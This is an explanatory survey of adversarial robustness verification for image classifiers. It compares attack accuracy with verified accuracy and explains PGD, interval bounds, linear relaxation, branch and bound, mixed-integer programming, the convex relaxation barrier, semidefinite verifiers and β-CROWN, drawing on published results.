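# The Gap Between Attack-Tested and Verified Robustness as a Measure of Progress in Neural Network Verification

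## What attacks and verifiers measure

Small changes to an image, often too faint for a person to see, can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples or counterexamples. They check a network for them with attacks, which search for a counterexample, and verifiers, which try to prove that none exists. The field of neural network verification develops verifiers, mostly with safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving and aircraft control in mind.

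Papers in the field usually report both the share of test images on which an attack fails and the share on which a verifier proves robustness. The true share of robust images lies between them. A smaller gap between the two figures does not necessarily mean that verifiers have improved, because a better attack or a different network can also narrow it.

### Margin, radius and accuracy

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and computes a score f_i(x) for each class i. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Write y for the correct class. The margin is the lead of y over its closest rival:

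m(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) )

A positive margin means a correct answer. Zero or below counts as an error.

The allowed inputs are every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the original input and ε is the perturbation radius. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which each pixel value may move by up to ε independently of the rest. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Radii for photographs are usually given in 255ths because image files store brightness in 255 steps, so a radius of 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets every value shift by up to eight steps. On handwritten digits, common radii go up to 0.3. This is large, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn any image into the same half-grey, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field.

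A network is robust at x₀ if the margin stays positive over the whole set. That is the same as saying that the smallest margin in the set,

m* = min m(x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

is above zero. Attacks and verifiers approach m* from opposite sides. An attack evaluates the margin at particular points in the set, so the lowest value it finds is m* or something higher. A verifier computes a number that is m* or something lower.

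For a collection of test inputs, robust accuracy R is the share with m* > 0. Usually nobody knows it. Attack accuracy A is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. Verified accuracy V, which many papers call certified accuracy, is the share on which a given verifier finds a proof in a given time. The ordering

V ≤ R ≤ A

needs only a short argument. A robust input has no counterexample, so no attack can find one, and every robust input counts toward A. And if the verifier never declares an input robust when a counterexample exists, every input that counts toward V is robust.

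V is a lower bound on R only if the verifier is sound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, point out that a verifier's code can have bugs even when the mathematics behind it is correct. V may then exceed R, and the gap between A and V shrinks because the verifier has certified inputs on which the network is not robust.

The ordering also requires A and V to be measured on the same inputs, but published tables sometimes use different ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with an attack accuracy of 32.30% and a verified accuracy of 32.6%. The attack figure covers the full test set, while the verified figure covers only the first 500 images, to save computing time, so the higher verified figure does not indicate a faulty verifier.

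The gap is A − V for one network, one radius and one set of inputs. It splits exactly:

A − V = (A − R) + (R − V)

A − R is the share of inputs with a counterexample that the attack missed. R − V is the share of inputs that are robust but that the verifier could not prove robust. A stronger attack reduces A − R, and a stronger verifier reduces R − V. Because R is unknown, their sum, A − V, does not show how much each part contributes.

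### Where each test input ends up

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested it at radius 2/255 with AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, and with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Their results place each test image in one of four groups.

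| Group | What happened | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | The network gets the unaltered image wrong | 20.79% |
| Attacked | The network gets the image right, but the attack finds a counterexample | 10.82% |
| Verified | The verifier proves that no counterexample exists | 65.08% |
| Unresolved | The attack finds nothing and the verifier finds no proof | 3.31% |

The attack accuracy, 68.39%, counts both the verified and the unresolved images. The gap is therefore the unresolved group, 331 of 10,000 images, and R lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. If all 331 are robust, the whole gap comes from the verifier failing to prove it, whereas if none are, it comes from the attack failing to find adversarial examples.

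Zhou and colleagues encounter the same group of instances when building benchmarks. When no verifier can prove an instance robust and no attack can break it, the benchmark has no ground truth for that instance. If a new verifier then reports a proof, nobody can easily check it.

The gap can overstate the number of unresolved inputs. A complete verifier, which would settle every input given unlimited time, sometimes finds a counterexample that the attack missed. That input is then resolved, but it stays in the gap if the paper reports the attack's own score as A.

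### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the allowed set, computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. If this step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point inside. It repeats this process for a fixed number of steps and can then restart from another random point. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used 200 steps and 10 restarts in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

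PGD follows local gradients, so it can stop at a local minimum of the margin when a lower one exists elsewhere in the allowed set. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, found no misclassified image within radius 0.1. Exhaustive search found one that the network classifies as a two.

AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining several attacks, some with access to the network's gradients and some without. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of robust image classifiers with the same name, adopts it as the standard test. Even so, one entry on the leaderboard has a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that network, so a figure for A means little unless the attack is named.

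Most verifiers also run a quick attack first. An attack takes far less computation than a proof, and if it finds a counterexample, no proof is needed.

### How a verifier builds a proof

These networks alternate between weighted sums and a nonlinear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Exact minimisation would be easy with weighted sums alone, but the ReLUs make it hard.

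**Interval bounds** require the least computation of any method. The method computes a range of possible values for every neuron, layer by layer, starting with the range x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε for each pixel. Gowal and colleagues write each range as a centre μ and a half-width r. A layer of weighted sums with weights W and offsets b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the half-width into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU acts on each end of the range. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The ranges contain every value a neuron can take, but they are loose because the method assumes all neurons can reach their extremes at once, even when they depend on the same pixels and cannot.

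Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence between neurons that interval bounds lose. Suppose the bounds so far place the input z of a ReLU between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off, so in both cases it is linear over the range. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable and its graph has a kink. The relaxation replaces this graph with the triangle around it, in which the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Finding the worst case over all the triangles is a linear program, which is slow to solve for large networks. Bound propagation methods such as CROWN therefore keep the upper line and a single lower line, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1, and substitute these lines layer by layer back to the input. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe α-CROWN,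 which tunes the slopes to get the highest bound. They also note that as the radius grows, more neurons become unstable and the relaxation of each gets looser.

Interval bounds and linear relaxations are both incomplete methods. If the bound is below zero, the verdict is "unknown", and running the method longer does not change it.

Branch and bound turns incomplete bounds into a complete verifier. It picks an unstable neuron and divides the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on (z ≥ 0) and one with it off (z ≤ 0). The neuron is linear in each case, which can tighten the bounds on the rest of the network. The procedure keeps splitting any case whose lower bound is not positive, unless it finds a counterexample. Li and colleagues explain that this process must end because, once every unstable neuron has been split, only linear constraints remain and a linear program gives the exact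 minimum.

An exact verifier can take too long to finish. With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k cases, and the general problem is NP-complete, so researchers set a time limit per image and V counts only the proofs completed within it. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes, used a linear relaxation if it timed out, and counted any image still unresolved as attackable. For a small digit classifier, 3 of 10,000 images timed out at radius 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3, which could lower V by at most 0.58 percentage points. On networks that are harder to verify, most images can time out, and V then depends heavily on the limit.

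### A worked example

Take a network with a single input x, free to range from −ε to ε, and suppose its margin is

m(x) = 0.03 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where two separate neurons compute the two ReLU terms. The terms always cancel. The margin is 0.03 whatever x is, so the network is robust at every radius and an attack could run forever without finding anything.

Interval bounds give each neuron an output between 0 and ε. In the worst combination, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs ε, so the bound is 0.03 − ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.03. This combination is impossible, because the second neuron outputs ε only when x = ε, and then the first neuron outputs ε too. Interval bounds still include it because they treat the two outputs as independent, although both depend on the same x.

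For the linear relaxation, l = −ε and u = ε, so the upper line is (x + ε)/2. The first neuron enters the margin with a plus sign and needs the lower line, αx. The second enters with a minus sign and needs the upper one:

0.03 + αx − (x + ε)/2 = 0.03 − ε/2 + (α − ½)x

The lowest value for x between −ε and ε is 0.03 − ε/2 − |α − ½|ε. With α = ½ this is 0.03 − ε/2, which is positive for ε below 0.06. With α = 0 or α = 1 it is 0.03 − ε, which is no better than the interval bound. In this example, choosing the slope well doubles the radius the verifier can prove, from 0.03 to 0.06.

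Splitting at x = 0 completes the verification. If x ≥ 0, both neurons output x and cancel, and if x ≤ 0, both output zero. The bound is therefore 0.03 in each case, for every ε.

| Radius ε | True minimum margin | Interval bound | Linear relaxation (α = ½) | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

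Suppose a test set consists entirely of inputs like this one, at radius 0.05. A and R are both 100%. With interval bounds, V is zero, so the gap is 100 points, all of it R − V. With the tuned relaxation, V is 100% and the gap is zero.

The gap also depends on how the network is built. A network with no ReLUs, whose margin is the constant 0.03, computes the same function, and interval bounds verify it at every radius. Certified training makes use of this by training networks so that their robustness is easier to prove.

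Splitting adds little computation here only because there is one pair of neurons. If the network has n independent inputs, each with its own cancelling pair, the margin is still 0.03. At ε = 0.05, each unsplit pair lowers the linear bound by 0.025, so a proof can leave one pair unsplit but not two. Branch and bound has to split the other n − 1 pairs in every combination of on and off, which for 21 pairs means 2²⁰ cases, about a million. No attack succeeds and R is still 100%, but whether V is 100% or zero depends on the time limit.

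### One network or two

The gap is easily confused with the difference between the best attack accuracy and the best verified accuracy that any network has reached. Li and colleagues compare these two records for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, in a leaderboard that runs to August 2022. The best verified accuracy was 40.06%, and the best accuracy under strong attacks was more than 65%. The top entry on RobustBench has since reached 73.71%. The best verified figure that Melis and colleagues list in 2026 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network designed so that its output cannot change by more than its input does. The difference between the records has grown from about 25 points to about 33.

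Someone could take this as verifiers falling behind. But the two figures belong to different networks. The leading attack-tested network is a very deep one that trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, while the best verified ReLU network on the list, at 35.84%, has seven layers. Write A₁ for the attack accuracy of the first network, and A₂ and V₂ for the two accuracies of the second. Then

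A₁ − V₂ = (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − V₂)

and with the published numbers, 37.87 = 37.02 + 0.85. Only the 0.85 is a gap in the sense defined above. Even a perfect verifier could not raise the seven-layer network's verified accuracy by more than that. The other 37 points are a difference in robustness under attack between two networks that differ in size, training data and training method.

Comparing one network's attack accuracy with another's verified accuracy can also make the gap look smaller than it is. De Palma trained a student network for verifiability with help from a teacher network of the same architecture that had been trained only against attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher's attack accuracy is 73.26% and the student's verified accuracy is 64.4%, a difference of less than nine points. The teacher's own verified accuracy is 1.2%, with up to 600 seconds per image, so its gap is about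 72 points.

Melis and colleagues estimated that their attack-trained teachers had roughly zero verified accuracy on every dataset, but this is weak evidence because they tried only ten images per dataset, with 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma verified 17.4% of 500 TinyImageNet images for a comparable teacher, and a network with that rate would still have no verified images in a sample of ten about one time in seven.

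## Exact verification of small image classifiers

Until 2017, researchers mostly tested defences against adversarial examples by attacking them, and newer attacks kept breaking the defences. Exact verifiers existed, but they were too slow for all but tiny networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used one of these verifiers, Reluplex, to check how close an attack came to finding the nearest misclassified image. Their network had 72 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. For each of ten digit images and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran the attack to find a nearby image that the network assigned to that class, then used Reluplex to search for the nearest one. Where Reluplex finished, the attack's images were on average within about 12% of the smallest possible ℓ∞ distance. On the network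 with ordinary training, it finished only 38 of the 90 searches.

### Two numbers in one table

Reporting an attack result next to a proved bound became common over the next few months. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks to minimise a bound based on the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. For each network they reported the error rate under PGD and an error rate that no attack could exceed. (Error is 100% minus accuracy, so the gap is the same size for both.) On MNIST at radius 0.1, these rates were 4.11% and 5.82%, a gap of 1.71 points. For a network with ordinary training, they were 81.68% and 100%.

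In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) compared their bound with the error under PGD because the true worst-case error was too hard to compute. Their network had one hidden layer, and they trained it with a different relaxation, a semidefinite program. PGD reached an error of about 16%, and their bound was 35%. Wong and Kolter's bound on the same network was 99%. The gap depended heavily on whether the network had been trained for the verifier in question.

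By May 2018, *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) included test error, PGD error and a proved upper bound on error as standard columns for three datasets. For an MNIST network trained adversarially, meaning on images altered by PGD, the PGD error was 4.66% and the bound was 100%. For a network trained for verification, the figures were 2.87% and 4.44%.

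### A binary variable for each unstable ReLU

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built a complete verifier fast enough to determine the true robust accuracy of some of these networks. The results below come from the version of the paper published in 2019.

They write the search for a counterexample as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. The network's weighted sums are linear already. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, and output h, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

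h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe the triangle used in linear relaxation. The solver starts from that relaxation and uses branch and bound to set each a to 0 or 1.

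Only unstable ReLUs need a switch, so tighter bounds l and u mean fewer switches. Tjeng and colleagues compute l and u with interval bounds, and run a slower linear program only on neurons whose sign the interval bounds leave undecided. They also drop any rival class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, this left an average of 121 unstable ReLUs out of 4,804. For more than 95% of the images, the solver finished without branching.

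Tjeng and colleagues measured how much tight bounds matter by loosening them. With tight bounds, the solver alone averaged 0.08 seconds per image. Computing the bounds over all possible images, instead of only those within the radius, raised this to 56 seconds. Replacing the lower and upper bounds, l and u, with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, raised the total time per image from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

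### Eleven networks, five of them settled

The main experiment covers eleven networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranging from 400 to 107,496 ReLUs. Eight were trained on Wong and Kolter's linear bound, one on the semidefinite bound, and two with adversarial training. The solver had 1,200 seconds per image. In the published table, a tick in the "Gap?" column means that the verifier settled every test image, so no gap remains. The last column here gives the share of images on which the solver ran out of time.

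| Network and training | Radius | PGD error | Verifier found a counterexample | Best earlier bound on error | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, linear bound | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73% | 4.45% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | none | 3.00% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 0 |
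| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 34.77% | 16.45% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 0 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, linear bound | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12% | 41.98% | 0.07% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 0 |
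| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, linear bound | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 53.59% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, linear bound | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 78.52% | 0.31% |

The second row is Wong and Kolter's own network. The verifier found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images, including those the network misclassifies unaltered, and proved the network robust on the other 95.62%. No one had previously determined the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at this radius. The verification took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

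That result also depended on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver. On the same encoding of the same network, the free solver Cbc narrowed the error only to between 4.30% and 4.82%, and GLPK, also free, only to between 3.50% and 7.30%.

### How much of the gap came from the attack

PGD missed counterexamples on all eleven networks. It missed them for 27 of 10,000 images on Wong and Kolter's network at radius 0.1, and for 976 on the network trained for radius 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD mostly failed on images whose nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the allowed set, probably because few starting points lead there. They pointed out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it to have its counterexamples near the edge.

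R is known for the five settled networks, so the old gap between PGD and the best earlier bound can be split into its two parts.

| Settled network | Gap before exact verification | Counterexamples PGD missed (A − R) | Robust but unproved (R − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Small convolutional, 0.2 | 7.96 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| Small convolutional, 0.3 | 12.33 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
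| Small convolutional, 0.4 | 23.27 | 9.76 | 13.51 |
| Two hidden layers, 0.1 | 6.38 | 0.71 | 5.67 |

(All figures are percentage points.) The verifier's looseness accounted for most of the gap in every case, but the attack's share ranged from 11% to 42%, so assuming a fixed split of the old gap would not have given the true robust accuracy.

### Where the time limit kept the gap open

The exact verifier did worst on one of the smallest networks, which was trained on the semidefinite bound. This network has only 500 ReLUs, but on average 298 of them were unstable, and the verifier could not rule out any rival class in advance. Raghunathan and colleagues' own verifier proved robustness for 372 of the images on which the exact verifier ran out of time. Counting those proofs would cut the unresolved share from 16.45% to 12.73%.

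The training method affected verification more than network size did. Two of the MNIST networks share a small convolutional architecture and were verified at the same radius. The one trained on the linear bound had 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds. The residual network, with more than 100,000 ReLUs, timed out on only 0.31% of images, partly because it misclassifies 73% of the unaltered images, which need no proof. Among the images it classifies correctly, the timeout rate is a little over 1%.

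Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the semidefinite network's first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. With the same verifier and time limit, timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. Test error rose slightly, from 4.18% to 4.22%, as did the share of images with a known counterexample, from 14.36% to 15.03%. So the gap narrowed by 13 points without any improvement in the verifier or any sign that the network had become more robust.

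In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to be easier to verify. With plain adversarial training on MNIST at radius 0.1, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19 of 100 images, even with an hour for each. After they pushed small weights to zero, it could do so for 89.13% of the full test set with a limit of two minutes per image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, they added a penalty on unstable ReLUs. Verified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the gap narrowed partly because the network did worse against the attack.

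### Binarized networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, went further by using networks in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. Finding a counterexample then becomes a problem in Boolean logic, which a satisfiability solver can solve without rounding errors. Exact verifiers for ordinary networks usually do not account for rounding in computer arithmetic. Jia and Rinard note that it is therefore possible to construct counterexamples for networks that such a verifier has certified as robust, so calling these verifiers exact requires some caution.

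They trained networks against PGD at a small or a large radius, then tested each at several radii. With two minutes per image, the solver never timed out on more than 0.01% of a test set. Verified accuracy was therefore practically equal to R, and almost the entire gap consisted of counterexamples that PGD had missed. These are the results for the larger of their two architectures:

| Dataset and test radius | Training radius | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Gap (points) |
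|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% | 3.79 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.3 | 94.82% | 93.71% | 1.11 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.1 | 92.56% | 75.35% | 17.21 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.3 | 92.19% | 88.55% | 3.64 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.1 | 86.98% | 40.14% | 46.84 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 87.90% | 77.59% | 10.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2/255 | 38.22% | 30.49% | 7.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8/255 | 32.45% | 31.20% | 1.25 |

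At every test radius, the gap narrowed as the training radius grew. None of this narrowing was progress in verification, because the verifier stayed the same and had almost no room for improvement.

The two accuracies also moved in opposite directions in several cases. On MNIST at test radius 0.2, training at the larger radius lowered PGD accuracy by 0.37 points and raised verified accuracy by 13 points. Anyone choosing between the two networks by PGD accuracy would have picked the much less robust one.

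PGD is at a particular disadvantage here because a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attack has to use the gradient of a smooth substitute, and the choice of substitute affects the results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Jia and Rinard got a PGD accuracy of 22.79% and a verified accuracy of 11.13% when they trained and attacked with one substitute, and 24.69% and 20.08% with another. They trained each network only once, so small differences may be noise. PGD can also miss many counterexamples on ReLU networks. The smaller MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained for radius 0.3 with the penalty on unstable ReLUs has a gap of 11.37 points. Jia and Rinard list its timeouts as 1.02%, so at least ten of those points must come from counterexamples that the 40-step PGD attack failed to find.

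In all of these studies, the networks that a verifier could settle completely, including binarized ones, were small or trained to be easy to verify. When the larger binarized MNIST network was trained at radius 0.3 without a penalty that simplifies the logical constraints, the solver timed out on 65% of 40 sampled images, with a limit of one hour per image. With the penalty, the solver needed about five milliseconds per image, but accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell much more, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

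## The convex relaxation barrier and the networks reused after it

Exact verifiers were too slow for most networks that hadn't been specially trained, so many researchers worked on incomplete verifiers instead. By 2019 they had published many relaxations, each a little tighter or faster than earlier ones. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that many of these verifiers share the same limit on how far they can narrow the gap. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute that limit for small image classifiers, and found that most of the gap remained for networks without certified training.

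### The best relaxation of each layer

Take one ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, and call its output h. A relaxation replaces the equation h = ReLU(z) with two inequalities,

lower(z) ≤ h ≤ upper(z),

where the lower curve is convex and the upper one concave. Doing this for every neuron turns the search for the smallest margin into a convex problem, which has no false minima to get stuck in. Interval bounds, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound all fit this description. They differ in the curves they use and in how thoroughly they solve the resulting problem.

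The tightest possible curves for a ReLU are the sides of the triangle used in linear relaxation. Write p* for the smallest margin when every ReLU has its triangle. A looser relaxation allows every point that the triangles allow, and usually more, so its minimum p cannot be higher:

p ≤ p* ≤ m*

Some verifiers work on the dual problem. They replace the equations that define the network with penalties for violating them, then search for the penalty weights that give the highest lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that the limit still applies, even when the verifier does not relax the ReLUs. For ReLU networks and several other common types, the best bound from this dual is exactly p*.

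The earlier example with two cancelling neurons shows how the limit arises. Its margin is 0.03 + h₁ − h₂, and both neurons receive the same input x. At x = 0, each neuron's triangle allows any output from 0 to ε/2. The relaxed problem therefore allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = ε/2, which gives a margin of 0.03 − ε/2, although the true minimum is 0.03. The tuned linear relaxation had already reached 0.03 − ε/2, so further tuning could not have helped.

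### Computing the limit

The triangles depend on the ranges l and u, so Salman and colleagues needed the tightest ranges the relaxation could give. Starting at the first layer, they solved two linear programs for each neuron, one for each end of its range, and used the results in the next layer. They then solved one more program for each rival class. They ran these programs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

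Their networks were small fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some had ordinary training, some adversarial training, and some training on Wong and Kolter's linear bound. On the fully connected MNIST networks they also ran PGD, Wong and Kolter's faster bound, and the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with an hour per image. These are some of the error rates for a design with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

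| Training | Radius | PGD error | Exact: counterexample found | Exact: not proved robust | Best layer-wise relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
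| Linear bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Linear bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Across all the MNIST results for ordinary and adversarial training, the best relaxation left 64% to 97% of Wong and Kolter's gap in place.

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the gap between PGD and the best relaxation is 45.73 points, and the exact verifier helps show how much of it comes from each. At least 27.22 of those points are images that the exact verifier proved robust and that no layer-wise relaxation can prove. PGD missed counterexamples for at least 0.39 points, and the exact verifier could not settle the remaining 18.12. So most of the gap comes from the relaxation, even if every unsettled image has a counterexample.

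For the networks trained on the linear bound, the limit is within 3 points of the true error, so the barrier is a problem mainly for networks trained without regard to verification. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier need not hinder certified training, where even loose interval bounds can work well.

For ten images from each dataset, they also searched for the largest radius at which the relaxation could prove robustness and the smallest at which PGD found a counterexample. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the proved radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for those trained on the linear bound. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the proved radius for every network. These ratios reflect both the looseness of the relaxation and any failure of PGD to find closer counterexamples, and ten images is a small sample, so they support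 the conclusion less strongly than the comparison with the exact verifier does.

### Ways around the barrier

The theorem covers verifiers that relax each ReLU as a function of its own input z over a fixed range. Salman and colleagues note that a verifier can do better by considering neurons in the same layer together, relaxing a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, or splitting unstable neurons into cases, as branch and bound does.

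*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that a verifier can get past the barrier without considering several neurons jointly. It introduces a tighter relaxation for single neurons, and its fast bound propagation method beats the best result possible for any verifier restricted by the barrier. "One neuron at a time" is therefore too broad a description of the restricted verifiers. Their relaxation of each neuron depends only on its pre-activation value z, not on which combinations of the previous layer's outputs produce z.

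Semidefinite relaxations are also outside the class. One network in the results of Salman and colleagues has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. It is almost certainly the network trained on Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite bound, because its test error, PGD error and exact results are identical to those that Tjeng and colleagues published for that network. The best layer-wise relaxation gives an error bound of 60.14%, against 34.77% from the semidefinite method. The network's training favoured the semidefinite method, but the result shows that the barrier does not apply to that method.

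### A semidefinite verifier for larger networks

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, applied this approach to convolutional networks with no training for verifiability. The method represents each ReLU by three constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) ≤ 0

The first two make both factors in the third non-negative, so their product must be zero and h must equal either 0 or z. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, but they contain products of variables. The semidefinite relaxation replaces these products with the entries of a matrix and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. This preserves some of the relationships between neurons that are lost when each ReLU is relaxed to a separate triangle.

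Standard solvers would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons. Dathathri and colleagues wrote a solver, SDP-FO, whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Each step mostly passes vectors forwards and backwards through the network, which GPUs do quickly. Every step also gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time.

The experiments used two architectures, CNN-A with about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 parameters, and CNN-B with about 20,000 neurons and 2 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the triangle relaxation verified 2.2% of images for the adversarially trained CNN-B, and SDP-FO verified 32.8%. PGD accuracy was 64.0%, so the gap between PGD and verified accuracy fell from 61.8 to 31.2 points. For a CNN-A trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, SDP-FO raised verified accuracy from 5.8% to 39.6%, compared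 with a PGD accuracy of 53.0%.

These comparisons use the same networks and the same 500 test images, so the narrowing reflects a better verifier. The verifier was slow, however, and could take up to three hours on a P100 GPU for a single instance. Dathathri and colleagues also report that the bounds loosened as networks grew.

### Four additions to bound propagation

Later papers kept reusing these networks, usually a set of one MNIST network and six CIFAR-10 networks. "Adv" in a name means adversarial training, "Mix" means a mixture of ordinary and adversarial training, and a final 4 marks a second version of the same design. Four methods tested on them form a sequence within the α,β-CROWN verifier, and each lets bound propagation use information that it previously could not use.

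**β-CROWN** let bound propagation use the conditions that branch and bound creates. Suppose the margin is at least 1 + x + y, with x and y each between −1 and 1. This bound can be as low as −1, so it doesn't prove that the margin is positive. Branch and bound then considers the case where a neuron with input 2x + y is on, meaning 2x + y ≥ 0. Earlier bound propagation treated that neuron as linear but still minimised over the whole square, including points where 2x + y is negative. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) subtracts β(2x + y) from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. The subtracted amount is never negative in this case, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = ½, the bound becomes 1 + y/2, which is at least ½, so the case is proved.

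Linear programming solvers could already use such conditions, but those solvers run poorly on GPUs. β-CROWN tunes β by gradient steps on many cases at once. Wang and colleagues report that it was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. It also verified more images than SDP-FO in about a thousandth of the time.

GCP-CROWN added cutting planes, or cuts, which are inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. In the cancelling example, h₂ ≤ h₁ is a cut, and adding it raises the bound to 0.03 without splitting. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and uses them in bound propagation on a GPU. If the network is large, the solver may find no cuts within the time limit.

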